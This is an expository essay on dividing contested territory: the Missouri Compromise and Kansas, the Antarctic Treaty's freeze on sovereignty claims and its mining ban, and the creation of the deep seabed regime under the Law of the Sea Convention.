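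In 1857 a proslavery convention at Lecompton drafted a constitution and offered Kansans a choice between accepting it "with" or "without" slavery. Even the version without slavery let owners keep the slaves they already had in Kansas. Free-state settlers boycotted the vote. Congress sent the constitution back to Kansans, who rejected it in August 1858. Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861. Popular sovereignty had taken almost seven years to produce a decision and had helped to split the country.

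Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom because his owner had taken him to live on free soil, including land north of 36°30′. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled against him and held that the ban of 1820 had been unconstitutional, so Congress could no longer lawfully restore that line or draw a similar one.

### Would a better line have held?

Finkelman reports that Edward Coles, a former governor of Illinois, blamed the politicians of the 1850s for the turmoil over slavery in the territories. Coles believed that the territories had been quiet and prosperous under the Northwest Ordinance, and that following the same pattern might have avoided the turmoil. Coles had a point. The Missouri Compromise line did not cover land that the country acquired later, and Congress, which had drawn the line, could repeal it by a simple majority. Each new state also brought two Senate seats, so settling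 the West could change who controlled Congress.

The location of the killings in Kansas also supports keeping the two sides apart. Watts finds that violence was worst where they lived side by side. Lawrence was firmly free-state and Lecompton was proslavery, and both towns had almost no political killings, while the countryside between them suffered repeated violence.

In December 1860 Senator John Crittenden of Kentucky proposed a constitutional amendment that would have fixed most of these flaws. It would have restored the line, extended it through all the western territories, applied it to any land the country acquired later and protected it against future amendments. President-elect Abraham Lincoln told fellow Republicans to reject it, partly because he thought it would encourage slaveholders to seek more land to the south. The Republicans rejected this better-designed line, so poor design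 cannot fully explain why the division failed.

### A practice that one side could not accept anywhere

A division works best when each side cares mainly about what happens in its own territory. Abolitionists cared about enslaved people wherever they lived, and a dividing line did nothing for those south of it. Abolitionists might still have accepted the line as better than slavery everywhere, but they would have had reason to reopen the question once their side was stronger.

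Most white Northerners were not abolitionists. James Lane, who became a leader of the free-state forces, said on arriving in Kansas that he "would as soon buy a negro as a mule". Lincoln thought slavery was wrong everywhere but proposed only to stop its spread, which he expected would eventually end it. Constituting America's *The Northwest Ordinance* quotes his argument that the founders had wanted slavery "in the course of ultimate extinction". Slaveholders also expected a limit to end slavery, and many would not accept one even if it left their existing property alone.

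Douglas thought that local voting could settle the matter. In Etcheson's account of his 1858 debates with Lincoln, Douglas treated white men's right to vote on slavery as the highest moral principle and took no position on slavery itself. Lincoln replied that slavery was a moral wrong. Popular sovereignty could satisfy only people who cared more about letting settlers vote than about whether the vote allowed slavery.

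Slaveholders could not ignore the free states, because enslaved people escaped to them. Congress included a clause on returning fugitives in 1787 and 1820 and passed the harsher Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, so people who hated slavery had to help enforce it. Owners travelling on the Ohio and Mississippi rivers also landed on the free side with their slaves. A free state could let them land, and tolerate slavery on its own soil, or stop them and anger neighbouring slave states.

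The flaws in the line explain why the conflict broke out when it did, over Kansas, but not why nobody could agree on a replacement. The moral disagreement seems more important for that. Historians of Kansas don't discuss space, but a similar problem could arise there. Two groups with different plans for different star systems could each take a share, but if one considered the other's plans an atrocity, it would object however far apart they were.

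### The people who had no say

Enslaved people had no part in any of these agreements, although the agreements determined whether they could be free. An owner in a slave state could still claim a person who had reached free soil. The census counted about 1.5 million enslaved people in 1820 and nearly 4 million in 1860. The Kansas Historical Society's list of political killings in the territory begins on 24 March 1855, with an African American whose name is unknown.

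A defender of the compromises could reply that refusing to bargain would have freed nobody. Congress could not have abolished slavery in the South in 1787 or 1820, and the bans probably kept it out of some places. Finkelman thinks that without political opposition, Illinois would probably have become a slave state in the 1820s.

That is a serious defence of limiting slavery, but a weaker defence of what the North gave in exchange. White politicians secured peace among themselves by promising to return other people to slavery, and suffered none of the harm themselves. The five tests of whether an arrangement held up don't measure this wrong, because if the line of 1820 had lasted another century, it could have passed all five while millions of people remained enslaved.

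Native nations had no part in the bargains either, although they lived on the land. Congress promised in Article 3 of the Northwest Ordinance that "their lands and property shall never be taken from them without their consent". Section 37 of the Kansas–Nebraska Act, reproduced in DocsTeach's *Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854*, also commits the government to observe its treaties with the tribes in those territories "faithfully and rigidly". Euston points out in *A Bit of Bull at Bull Creek* that the United States had already pushed some of these peoples off their land in the east. Settlers began rushing into Kansas almost as soon as the act passed. They fought over whether to allow slavery there, and neither side proposed returning the land to the tribes.

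## How has the Antarctic Treaty kept seven territorial claims suspended?

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and most other states recognise none of the claims. In the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, both groups agreed to leave the dispute unresolved. No claimant gave up its claim, no state had to recognise another's, and nothing a state does there while the treaty is in force can count for or against a claim. States have not fought over the continent since. But nobody has found minerals there that would be profitable to extract, and several claimants maintain settlements, maps and seabed claims in case the freeze ends.

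### Rival claims before 1959

Antarctica never had a native population, so its claimants displaced nobody. Britain made the first claim in 1908, and New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina had followed by the early 1940s. Most of the claims are wedges that narrow towards the South Pole. Britain claims 20 to 80 degrees west, Argentina 25 to 74, and Chile 53 to 90, so all three claim the 21 degrees between 53 and 74 west. That strip contains most of the Antarctic Peninsula, which has the mildest climate on the continent and is the easiest part to reach from South America.

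No country claims the wedge between 90 and 150 degrees west, the largest unclaimed piece of land on Earth. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised no one else's, but both said that their activities in Antarctica gave them a basis for claiming territory later (Beck 1994, *Who Owns Antarctica?*).

The overlapping claims led to frequent quarrels and, in the late 1940s, to fears of a naval clash. In February 1952 Argentine military personnel at Hope Bay, near the tip of the Peninsula, fired over the heads of a British party that had come to rebuild a base. Beck records that British diplomats privately called the incident an "act of war", but the two governments settled it with an exchange of notes.

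In May 1955 Britain applied to the International Court of Justice for a ruling against Argentina and Chile. Neither country would accept the court's jurisdiction, and in March 1956 the court removed the cases from its list.

In 1948 the United States proposed that it and the seven claimants run the continent together. Chile responded with a proposal by Julio Escudero, a law professor, for a standstill. States would agree that, for a limited number of years, nothing they did in Antarctica would affect anyone's rights there. Governments did not take up the idea at the time, but Escudero was later one of the three men who signed the Antarctic Treaty for Chile.

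Twelve countries first tried a similar arrangement during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. They worked in Antarctica on the informal understanding that their stations would not affect any claim. The Soviet Union put stations in the sector that Australia claims, and the United States built one at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet. Both countries wanted to stay when the programme ended. The claimants could hardly evict a superpower, so they had good reason to want an agreement that its stations would not affect their claims. In 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries to negotiate, and all twelve signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959.

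### The wording of Article IV

Article IV contains the freeze. Its text, in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), has two paragraphs. The first lists three things that a state does not do by signing:

- Under clause 1(a), it does not renounce "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". This protects the seven claimants.
- Under clause 1(b), it does not renounce or weaken any "basis of claim" it may have. This protects the United States and the Soviet Union, which had grounds for a claim but had not made one.
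- Under clause 1(c), it does not change its position on whether other states' claims are valid. This protects states that recognise no claims, and also Britain, Argentina and Chile, which reject one another's.

Under the second paragraph, nothing done while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any right of sovereignty. The paragraph also bans making new claims or enlarging existing ones.

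The word "denying" in Article IV protects claimants that leave most of their sectors empty. Without the treaty, a country that claimed a large part of Antarctica and rarely went there could lose its claim, as Spain did with the island of Palmas. Article IV stops rivals from using the country's absence as evidence against its claim.

The table shows how three states with incompatible views can all sign the same article.

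| State | Its view of sovereignty | Clause that protects this view | What it agrees not to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | It owns about two-fifths of Antarctica | 1(a) | Strengthen or enlarge its claim |
| Japan | Nobody owns any of Antarctica | 1(c) | Make a claim, or use its own research there as evidence against Australia's |
| United States | Nobody owns any of it yet, but the United States could claim part | 1(b) and 1(c) | Turn its basis of claim into a claim |

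The treaty does not require any country to recognize another's claim, and it does not stop claimants from repeating their old claims. British Foreign Office minister Doughty (2025) told a parliamentary committee that Britain was the first country to claim territory in Antarctica and the first to ratify the treaty, and he saw no conflict between the two.

### An example: building a station

China has five stations in Antarctica and wants to build a sixth in Marie Byrd Land, most of which is unclaimed. Kobe University law professor Shibata writes that China presented a draft environmental evaluation of the project at the treaty parties' 2025 meeting in Milan.

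Under the default rules, a staffed station and a declaration of sovereignty would probably give China good title to at least the surrounding area, since France obtained Clipperton Island with much less.

Under the treaty, China cannot declare sovereignty over Marie Byrd Land, because that would be a new claim. The years its scientists spend there do not count as occupation. The United States, whose explorer Richard Byrd named the area after his wife, therefore keeps whatever basis it has for a claim there without needing to build a rival station or protest.

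China has run its Zhongshan station since 1989 in the part of Antarctica that Australia claims. Normally, a state that lets another build on its territory for decades risks appearing to accept the other's rights there. Under the treaty, neither China's presence nor Australia's tolerance of it weakens Australia's claim, and China does not recognise Australian sovereignty by being there.

A station does bring other benefits. It can earn a country a vote in Antarctic decisions. China gained its vote in 1985, the year it opened its first station. A station also provides an airstrip or a harbour, experienced staff and knowledge of the area. If the treaty ever ended, activity from the treaty years should still not count as evidence of title, because Article IV excludes acts that took place while the treaty was in force and sets no date after which they start to count. But a country with people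 and buildings already in place could begin occupying the land immediately, long before a country without them could get there.

### The rules that support the freeze

A promise that presence creates no rights might mean little if states could station troops in Antarctica, so Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It still lets soldiers support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

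Under Article VII, any state with a vote can send observers to any station, ship or aircraft in Antarctica at any time. The observers need no permission from whoever claims the land, so nobody has to decide whose permission would count. States carried out more than 50 inspections between 1961 and 2015, according to *Antarctic Treaty* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation. In January 2026, the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations.

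Voting rights give states a reason to invest in science. The twelve original signatories have permanent votes, but a country that joins later has one only while it does "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. All 29 current voting states (the consultative parties) must approve a measure before it takes effect. A claimant therefore has no more power over its own sector than Poland or Uruguay has, but it can block any measure that threatens its claim.

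The treaty is also difficult to change or leave. An amendment needs the agreement of all consultative parties. Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty entered into force, any of them has been able to demand a conference to review it, but none has. The conference could approve an amendment by majority vote, but every consultative party would still have to ratify it. If any had not done so within two years, any party to the treaty could give two years' notice and leave. Leaving this way would therefore take about four years after a majority approved an amendment.

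Finally, the parties can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if all sides consent. Such a clause would be weak in most treaties, but here it prevents any state from forcing a judgment on sovereignty, as Britain tried to do in 1955, and so ending the freeze.

### From a mining convention to a mining ban

The 1959 treaty does not mention minerals. During the energy crises of the 1970s, governments began to wonder whether there was oil under Antarctica, and the freeze on claims did not settle who could license drilling. Australia believed it could license drilling in the sector it claimed, while Japan and the United States believed it could not.

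After years of talks, the parties finalised a convention on mineral resources in 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict controls and given claimants a place on the committees regulating mining in their sectors. In practice, it needed the support of every claimant to enter into force.

Australia and France refused to ratify the convention. Two oil spills in early 1989 had turned public opinion against mining, according to the Jockey Club Museum of Climate Change's *Environmental Protocol*. One was from the Argentine ship *Bahía Paraíso*, which ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the other was from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that Australian Prime Minister Bob Hawke, under pressure from campaigners and the opposition leader, rejected the convention against his officials' advice.

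Australia and France then persuaded the others to negotiate a ban. The parties signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection in Madrid in October 1991, and it took effect in January 1998. Article 7 prohibits "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research".

The mining ban made the sovereignty problem easier because the parties no longer had to decide how much each claim was worth in order to share out licences and royalties. This allowed the freeze on claims to survive, since mining was the one activity that would have forced the parties to choose between owners.

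### What can happen in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty, which has no end date, nor the mining ban expires in 2048, although many people believe otherwise. For example, the full headline of CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018) says that the ban lasts "until 2048". The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* describes the "50-year ban" as a common misconception. In 2048 the rules for amending the Protocol change, but only if someone asks for it.

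Until then, lifting the ban requires the agreement of every consultative party. From 14 January 2048, fifty years after the Protocol took effect, any one of them can call a review conference. Article 25 sets out what would have to happen next:

1. A majority of the parties would have to adopt an amendment, including at least three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of them.
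2. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties would have to ratify it, including all 26 from 1991. Each of the 26 therefore has a veto.
3. A binding set of rules on mining would have to be in force first, with an agreed way of deciding whether any mining is acceptable. These rules would also have to safeguard the interests of claimants and of everyone else whom Article IV protects.

The one way around the vetoes is to leave the Protocol. If the conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment has not entered into force within three years, any party can give notice and leave two years later. The earliest a party could leave this way is therefore 2053.

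The United States insisted on a way out of the mining ban. *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban*, a 2024 article in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick, cites evidence given to Congress that the first Bush administration had refused to sign a ban with no exit. It also reports that the chief American delegate, Curtis Bohlen, argued that future generations should have the right to decide. His argument has some force, because people in 1991 could not know what the world would need in 2050, and an agreement with no exit might have given countries a reason to stay out. But a known exit date also lets countries know when to be ready.

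Leaving the Protocol would not make mining easy. A state that left would still be bound by the Antarctic Treaty, so it would own neither the land nor any exclusive right to the ore. *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*, by William Muntean of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that Articles IV and VII of the treaty together remove property rights and business secrecy. A company could not keep a competitor away from its oil field, and inspectors from other countries could examine its site.

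The treaty parties reaffirmed the ban in 2023, according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023). Daily Maverick reports that 24 of the 29 consultative parties had sponsored the proposal. The other five let it pass.

### Preparing for the end of the freeze

Claimants still act like owners, even though activity under the treaty cannot legally strengthen their claims. Argentina keeps families and a school at Esperanza, its base at Hope Bay, where its soldiers fired over the heads of the British in 1952. It sent a pregnant woman there, and in 1978 her son became the first person known to have been born on the Antarctic mainland. Chile opened a civilian village, Villa Las Estrellas, on King George Island in 1984, and the first Chilean birth there followed later that year.

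Maps and place names are an inexpensive way for countries to assert their claims. Since 2010 Argentine law has required schools to use a map that shows the country's Antarctic sector at the same scale as the mainland. In 2012 Britain named a large part of its sector Queen Elizabeth Land, and Argentina, which also claims much of that area, protested.

Norway's 1939 claim had no defined southern limit, because Norway objected to wedge-shaped claims extending to a pole. In 2015 its government stated that the claim reaches the South Pole, and presented this as a clarification of the original claim. CleanTechnica considers it an enlargement, which Article IV forbids. The original wording does not settle the matter, and this ambiguity makes a vague claim useful to a claimant.

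The seabed has caused a more technical dispute. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state has rights over its continental shelf. If the shelf extends more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, the state submits data about the shelf's outer edge to a UN commission. Submitting data on the shelf off Antarctica implies that there is a coastal state there, which most countries deny. But a claimant that submitted nothing might look as if it had given up its claim.

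Claimants have dealt with this problem in several ways:

- Australia, in 2004, and Norway, in 2009, included data on the Antarctic shelf but asked the commission not to consider it for the time being.
- New Zealand, Britain and France left Antarctica out of their submissions and reserved the right to add it later.
- Argentina included its Antarctic shelf in 2009 without asking the commission to leave it aside. Other countries objected, and the commission did not examine that part.
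- Chile made a submission for part of its Antarctic shelf in 2022.

Claimants argue that their continental shelf claims are not new, since rights to a shelf come automatically with the coast. This argument is reasonable only if one accepts the claim to the coast, and Article IV leaves that question open. Australia and Norway's approach fits the freeze best because it preserves their position without asking anyone to rule on it.

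Governments may have domestic reasons for these gestures, since voters in Argentina and Chile learn at school that the territory is theirs. The gestures also insure against the freeze collapsing. A claimant that sees even a small chance of that may want a village in Antarctica, particularly if its rival has one. So far this competition has been cheap and harmless, and it may even help the freeze to last, because it lets governments look firm at home without changing the legal status of their claims.

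### Disputes at the meetings since 2024

The consultative parties meet every year, but recent meetings have achieved little on the most contested questions. Kobe University's *46 ATCM現地調査報告* (2024), a report by academic observers at the 2024 meeting in Kochi, India, describes a "dampened" atmosphere in which Chinese and Russian opposition had prevented notable results on subjects including emperor penguins and plastic pollution. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the two countries had blocked special protection for the penguins for the third year in a row.

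The parties also could not agree on applications from Belarus and Canada for consultative status, which carries a vote. Ukraine blocked Belarus, Russia's ally, and China and Russia blocked Canada, as Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) explains. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2025) reports that the 2025 meeting again reached no consensus on either country.

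The next meeting, in Hiroshima in May 2026, went much the same way. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) records no consensus on admitting Canada, Belarus or Türkiye as voters. An "overwhelming majority" wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, after the International Union for Conservation of Nature listed it as endangered in April. According to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026), the chair, Hideki Uyama, told reporters that China had "strongly opposed" this and that Russia had sided with China. China accepted that the penguins were at risk but called the step premature. Ukraine's delegation also accused Russia of detaining a Ukrainian scientist, which the Russians disputed, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*.

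At the meeting, the parties did agree to create two protected areas, revise the plans for thirteen more and welcome the American inspection report, even though the report covered Chinese and Russian stations.

None of these disputes was about who owns Antarctica. The consensus rule that lets two countries block protection for penguins also lets any one of the 29 consultative parties block a change to Article IV. A freeze stays in force without new decisions, so it can survive a deadlock that would end an arrangement that had to issue licences or share out money.

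The dispute over which countries get a vote is more worrying. The treaty offers countries a vote in exchange for research. Kobe University's observers noted that in 2024 western European states gave the political situation as a reason for refusing Belarus a vote. If a country can do the research and still be refused because of its alliances, the offer becomes less credible, and other countries have less reason to join on the treaty's terms.

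The freeze does leave a practical gap in regulating tourism. Beck counted about 8,460 visitors in 1992–93, and almost 120,000 came in 2024–25. Under Article VIII, inspectors and exchange scientists answer only to their own country's courts, but the treaty has no similar rule for tourists. In 1989 an Australian parliamentary report called the regulation of tourists in Australia's sector "an exercise of our sovereignty". Other countries could hardly accept rules on that basis, and the parties are still negotiating a common framework more than thirty years later.

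### The Russian oil surveys

In February 2020 the Russian state company Rosgeo announced that it had found signs of more than 500 billion barrels of oil and gas resources in the Southern Ocean. Its ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, had surveyed the rock under the seabed with sound waves. The Maritime Executive's *UK's Parliament Probes Russian Oil Exploration in Antarctica* reports that some of the surveys probably took place in the sector that Britain claims. Nobody has drilled to confirm the estimate or knows how much could be recovered.

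The mining ban allows scientific research, and a seismic survey looks the same whether it is meant to study how continents split or to find oil. Russia's stated aims include both science and resources. Daily Maverick (2025) quotes an August 2020 Russian government order whose goals include an information base for forecasting the "mineral resource potential of Antarctica". It also reports that the political geographer Klaus Dodds, who gave evidence to British MPs, noted the Russian view that state-funded research need not lead to mining.

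In *The UK and the Antarctic environment* (2025), the MPs on the Environmental Audit Committee concluded that the nature and intent of the surveys "cast doubt on compliance" with the ban. The committee's press release, reproduced in Battle Updates' *Geopolitical competition straining peace and environmental protection in Antarctica* (2025), was more cautious and treated the allegations as unproven. The British government has not declared a breach. In the parliamentary answer *Antarctica*, Doughty (2025) said only that the treaty requires advance notice of all activities and that Britain scrutinises other countries' plans.

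The surveys look more like hedging than preparation for imminent mining. Knowing where the oil might be would help Russia in any negotiation after 2048, and surveying costs far less than drilling. Daily Maverick (2024) found a 2017 report by a Rosgeo subsidiary that described the study of Antarctic minerals as "geopolitical". Article III of the treaty offers a partial check by requiring the parties to exchange scientific results and make them freely available as far as practicable. Publishing its full survey data would give a country a much stronger case that the work is science.

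### Would the freeze survive a valuable discovery?

Japanese officials opened the Hiroshima meeting by calling the treaty "one of the most successful models of collaboration and trust among nations", and plenty of evidence supports that description. The seven claims are still in place, and no party has announced a new one. The Cold War did not spread to the continent, although both superpowers had stations there. When Britain and Argentina fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia in 1982, the fighting stayed north of 60 degrees south, where the treaty area begins, and diplomats from both countries kept attending Antarctic meetings.

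The freeze on claims survived the Falklands War between two of the claimants, Britain and Argentina. The two countries were also rivals in Antarctica and had already come close to fighting there. This makes the war particularly good evidence that the freeze is durable, even though both arguably had little to gain by opening a second front in Antarctica in winter.

Sceptics answer that nobody has ever had a reason to break the treaty. Muntean's article for CSIS cites a geologist's estimate from 2018 that oil would have to cost more than $200 a barrel before drilling in Antarctica paid. The price has never exceeded about $150. Ice up to three miles thick covers more than 98% of the land. Sea ice keeps out even heavy icebreakers for much of the year, and icebergs as large as Jamaica can drift through the surrounding ocean. The continent has no commercial ports, airports or hospitals. Muntean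 regards the legal obstacles to mining as substantial but thinks the natural ones matter much more, because governments cannot remove them by changing the law.

This is the same difficulty as with the invented island where only moss grew, though it is slightly less serious here because governments did think during the energy crises that Antarctic oil might become valuable. They negotiated rules for it over several years, and nobody started drilling in the meantime. But a distant hope of oil is much less tempting than a field that would be profitable now. Robots or cheaper drilling could change that, and Muntean mentions new technology as one of the things that could make mining more feasible.

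The sea around Antarctica better shows what might happen, because people do make money there. Article VI preserves states' rights on the high seas, so their ships can fish. In 1980 the parties signed a separate convention on marine life, whose commission also decides by consensus. In 2016 the commission created a marine protected area of 1.55 million square kilometres in the Ross Sea, after Russia dropped its objection. It has not created another since, and Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, counts ten consecutive years of failure.

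A rule that spread the catch of krill, a small crustacean, over several areas lapsed in 2024 because China and Russia blocked its renewal. Daily Maverick reports that several parties at the 2025 treaty meeting linked the lapse to "the highest krill catch in the region for decades". The fishery has shown that the parties find it harder to agree on limits once some of them profit from not having any, but it has not brought back any fighting over territory.

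On this evidence, the freeze can survive hostility between the treaty's members. It has not been tested by a valuable discovery on land, and the krill dispute gives some reason to doubt that the parties would show the same restraint if they made one.

### A club of 29

Critics have long objected that a small group of mostly wealthy states runs a tenth of the world's land. The treaty has 58 parties, 29 of which can vote, while the United Nations has 193 members. Any UN member may join, but to vote it must run a research programme in Antarctica, the most expensive continent to work on. Developing countries challenged the system at the UN from the early 1980s. They wanted Antarctica to be treated as common heritage, as governments had recently agreed for the deep seabed. Beck quotes Pakistan's government arguing in 1991 that protecting the continent was the responsibility of "the entire international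 community".

The voting states could defend themselves even then. Beck estimated that the treaty parties contained about 70% of the world's population, since China, India and Brazil had joined. The group has also admitted seventeen new voting members since 1961, including several poorer countries, and has kept no mining income, because there is none. This is a reasonable defence of what the members have done so far, but it does not justify leaving the decisions to them if mining ever becomes possible.

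Countries outside the treaty have mostly not challenged the arrangement. Article IV does not bind them, so they could in principle claim the unclaimed sector. The parties have promised in Article X to make "appropriate efforts" to prevent activity that conflicts with the treaty, but the cost of reaching Antarctica has probably done more to keep other countries away. NTI lists Iran, which is not a party, among the countries that have shown an interest in Antarctic resources.

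Treaty meetings are closed to the public, and critics speak of an "Ice Curtain". The minutes of the Hiroshima meeting came out less than a month after it ended, following pressure from Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea. In *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*, Walters (2026) thinks this may be the fastest publication yet.

Two of the treaty's best-known critics eventually joined it. Malaysia, which had led the campaign at the UN, acceded in 2011 and Pakistan in 2012, but neither has a vote.

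## How did the deep seabed become common property, and why were the rules rewritten?

In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the deep seabed and its minerals belonged to humankind as a whole. Governments took another twelve years to agree on rules for mining it, and several of the countries whose companies were preparing to mine rejected the result. In 1994 a new agreement removed most of what those countries disliked. Nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially by then, but coastal states had already taken a large part of the ocean floor.

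### Malta's proposal

Malta's Permanent Mission to the United Nations raised the subject of the deep seabed in August 1967, less than three years after the country became independent. Its *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item* (1967) proposed a treaty barring states from appropriating the ocean floor beyond existing national limits. An international agency would control all activity there as "a trustee for all countries", and the profits would go mainly to poor countries.

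On 1 November Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, explained the idea in a speech that lasted all morning and continued after lunch. The record of the morning, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), shows how much he expected from manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of ore on the ocean floor. Using figures from a book by John Mero, Pardo said the nodules of the Pacific contained enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for 150,000 at 1960 rates of use, while known reserves on land would last 40 and 100 years. Mero thought a company could mine, ship and process a ton of nodules for $28.50 and recover metals worth $40 to $100.

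Pardo called commercial mining "imminent". He feared a scramble for the seabed bigger than the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa and Asia. Even where there was no ore, countries might want the ocean floor for missile sites or devices that track submarines.

The law of the time encouraged this. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed the resources of the American continental shelf, the shallow ledge that extends from the coast, and other governments followed with their own claims. A 1958 convention then gave each coastal state rights over its shelf down to a depth of 200 metres, or deeper if anyone could exploit the resources there. A country's shelf therefore grew as technology improved. Pardo cited a Japanese law professor, Shigeru Oda, who concluded that all the world's seabed was already part of some country's shelf.

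Some poor countries with long coastlines might have liked such a division. Pardo told them that its benefits were an "utter illusion", since countries with the technology to mine a rich deposit would not leave it alone just because it belonged in theory to a state that could not mine it.

Nii Odunton (2012), who then headed the organisation that now regulates seabed mining, credited Pardo's speech with the greatest impact ever on the rule of law in the oceans. But Pardo badly misjudged when mining would begin, as did the people who spent the next fifteen years writing rules for it.

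### A ban that the mining countries had not agreed to

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the seabed beyond national limits until an international regime existed. It also declared that nobody should recognise any claim there. The vote was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to the catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). Slightly less than half of the UN's 126 members voted in favour.

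This moratorium resembled the Antarctic freeze and would end when the new regime began. But the states with claims in Antarctica had agreed to suspend them, whereas most of the countries that might soon be able to mine the seabed voted against the moratorium. Those countries did not consider themselves bound by it, because the General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters.

The Assembly had more success a year later with a less demanding text. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. It called the seabed and its resources beyond national jurisdiction "the common heritage of mankind" and said that no state or person could appropriate them. Scientific research there could not support a claim, a rule that already applied in Antarctica. A treaty would later set up a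 regime and share out the benefits, paying particular attention to poor countries.

The declaration prohibited rights "incompatible with the international regime to be established" but did not repeat the ban on mining. A mining company could argue that its rights were not incompatible with a regime that did not exist yet, while its opponents could answer that nobody could acquire rights until the regime existed. The declaration also described the limits of the common area as "yet to be determined", which gave coastal states time to move them outwards.

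### What common heritage meant in 1982

Negotiations from 1973 to 1982 produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which deals with the deep seabed in Part XI. The International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints the original text alongside the later changes.

Part XI of the Convention applies to the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of it, and no state, company or person may appropriate it. All rights to its mineral resources belong to "mankind as a whole". The Convention uses "resources" for deposits still in the ground, which nobody may sell, and "minerals" for what has been brought up, which a company that follows the rules can own and sell. Part XI does not cover fish, and the water above the Area remains high seas.

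Common heritage goes further than the rule for fishing on the high seas, because a miner needs permission and must share some of the gains.

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, acts on humankind's behalf. Every party to the Convention belongs to it and has one vote in its Assembly. A Council of 36 members decides on mining applications and adopts rules. The Authority must share the financial benefits of mining equitably, giving particular consideration to developing countries and to peoples that are not yet independent.

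Negotiators disagreed most about who would do the mining. Many developing countries wanted the Authority to do all of it, while industrial countries wanted it only to issue licences to companies. A conference paper published by the United Nations acknowledged that the Authority did not control the necessary technology and would need a "special relationship" with those who did. The compromise was a parallel system in which companies could mine if a member state sponsored them, and the Authority would have a mining company of its own, the Enterprise. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Private miners would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market.

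Part XI also limited production, because cheap metal from the seabed could hurt countries that mined the same metals on land. In a 1975 conference record released by the CIA, one delegate argued that unplanned seabed mining would ruin mining projects across the developing world. His own country, however, imported about $400 million of minerals a year and would have gained from lower prices.

The limit applied to nickel for up to 25 years. Seabed miners could supply no more than the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand grew by 100,000 tonnes in those five years and by another 100,000 tonnes since, the ceiling would be 100,000 + 60,000 = 160,000 tonnes a year. The Authority would set aside 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise, leaving 122,000 tonnes for everybody else. Since one mining plan could produce at most 46,500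 tonnes, that was enough for two of the largest mines and part of a third.

These rules regulated in great detail an industry that did not exist. According to the United Nations record of the talks, negotiators wrote them "on the basis of assumptions which might prove to be wrong".

### The company draws the line and the Authority picks a side

The Enterprise also needed somewhere to mine. The Authority had no survey ships, so the negotiators made companies find sites for it. An annex to the Convention sets out the procedure, which works like this for an invented company:

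1. The company explores 225,000 square kilometres of seabed, which it thinks is enough for two mines.
2. It divides the site into two parts of equal estimated value. The east has 12 kilograms of nodules per square metre and the west has 6, so the company draws its line to make the east 75,000 square kilometres and the west 150,000. Each part contains 900 million tonnes of nodules. If all the nodules are equally rich and equally cheap to collect, the two parts are worth the same, say $5 billion each.
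3. It gives the Authority all its data on both parts.
4. The Authority has 45 days to choose. It picks the east, which becomes a "reserved area" for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
5. The company receives a contract for the west.

Parents use the same method when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. The child who cuts expects to get the slice the other leaves, and so has a good reason to cut evenly, without either child needing to trust the other. The seabed version also saved the Authority the cost of exploring, because the company paid to survey both parts.

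However, two children sharing a cake can both see it, whereas the Authority mostly sees what the company shows it. Suppose the company knows that the east is worth $6 billion and the west $4 billion, but the data it submits make them look equal. If the Authority chooses at random, the company still gets $5 billion on average, the same as from an honest division. It gains only if it can influence the choice. For example, it could withhold some good samples from the east so that the west looks slightly better. The Authority would then take the west, leaving the company with the part worth $6 billion.

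The annex lets the Authority have an independent expert check that the company has submitted all its data. That would help against a company that hides samples, but less against one that takes few samples in places it expects to be rich.

Unlike the second child, the Authority also could not use what it chose. It had no money or mining equipment, so a reserved area was worth very little to it. Developing countries therefore had good reason to insist on funding and technology for the Enterprise as well as a fair division of sites.

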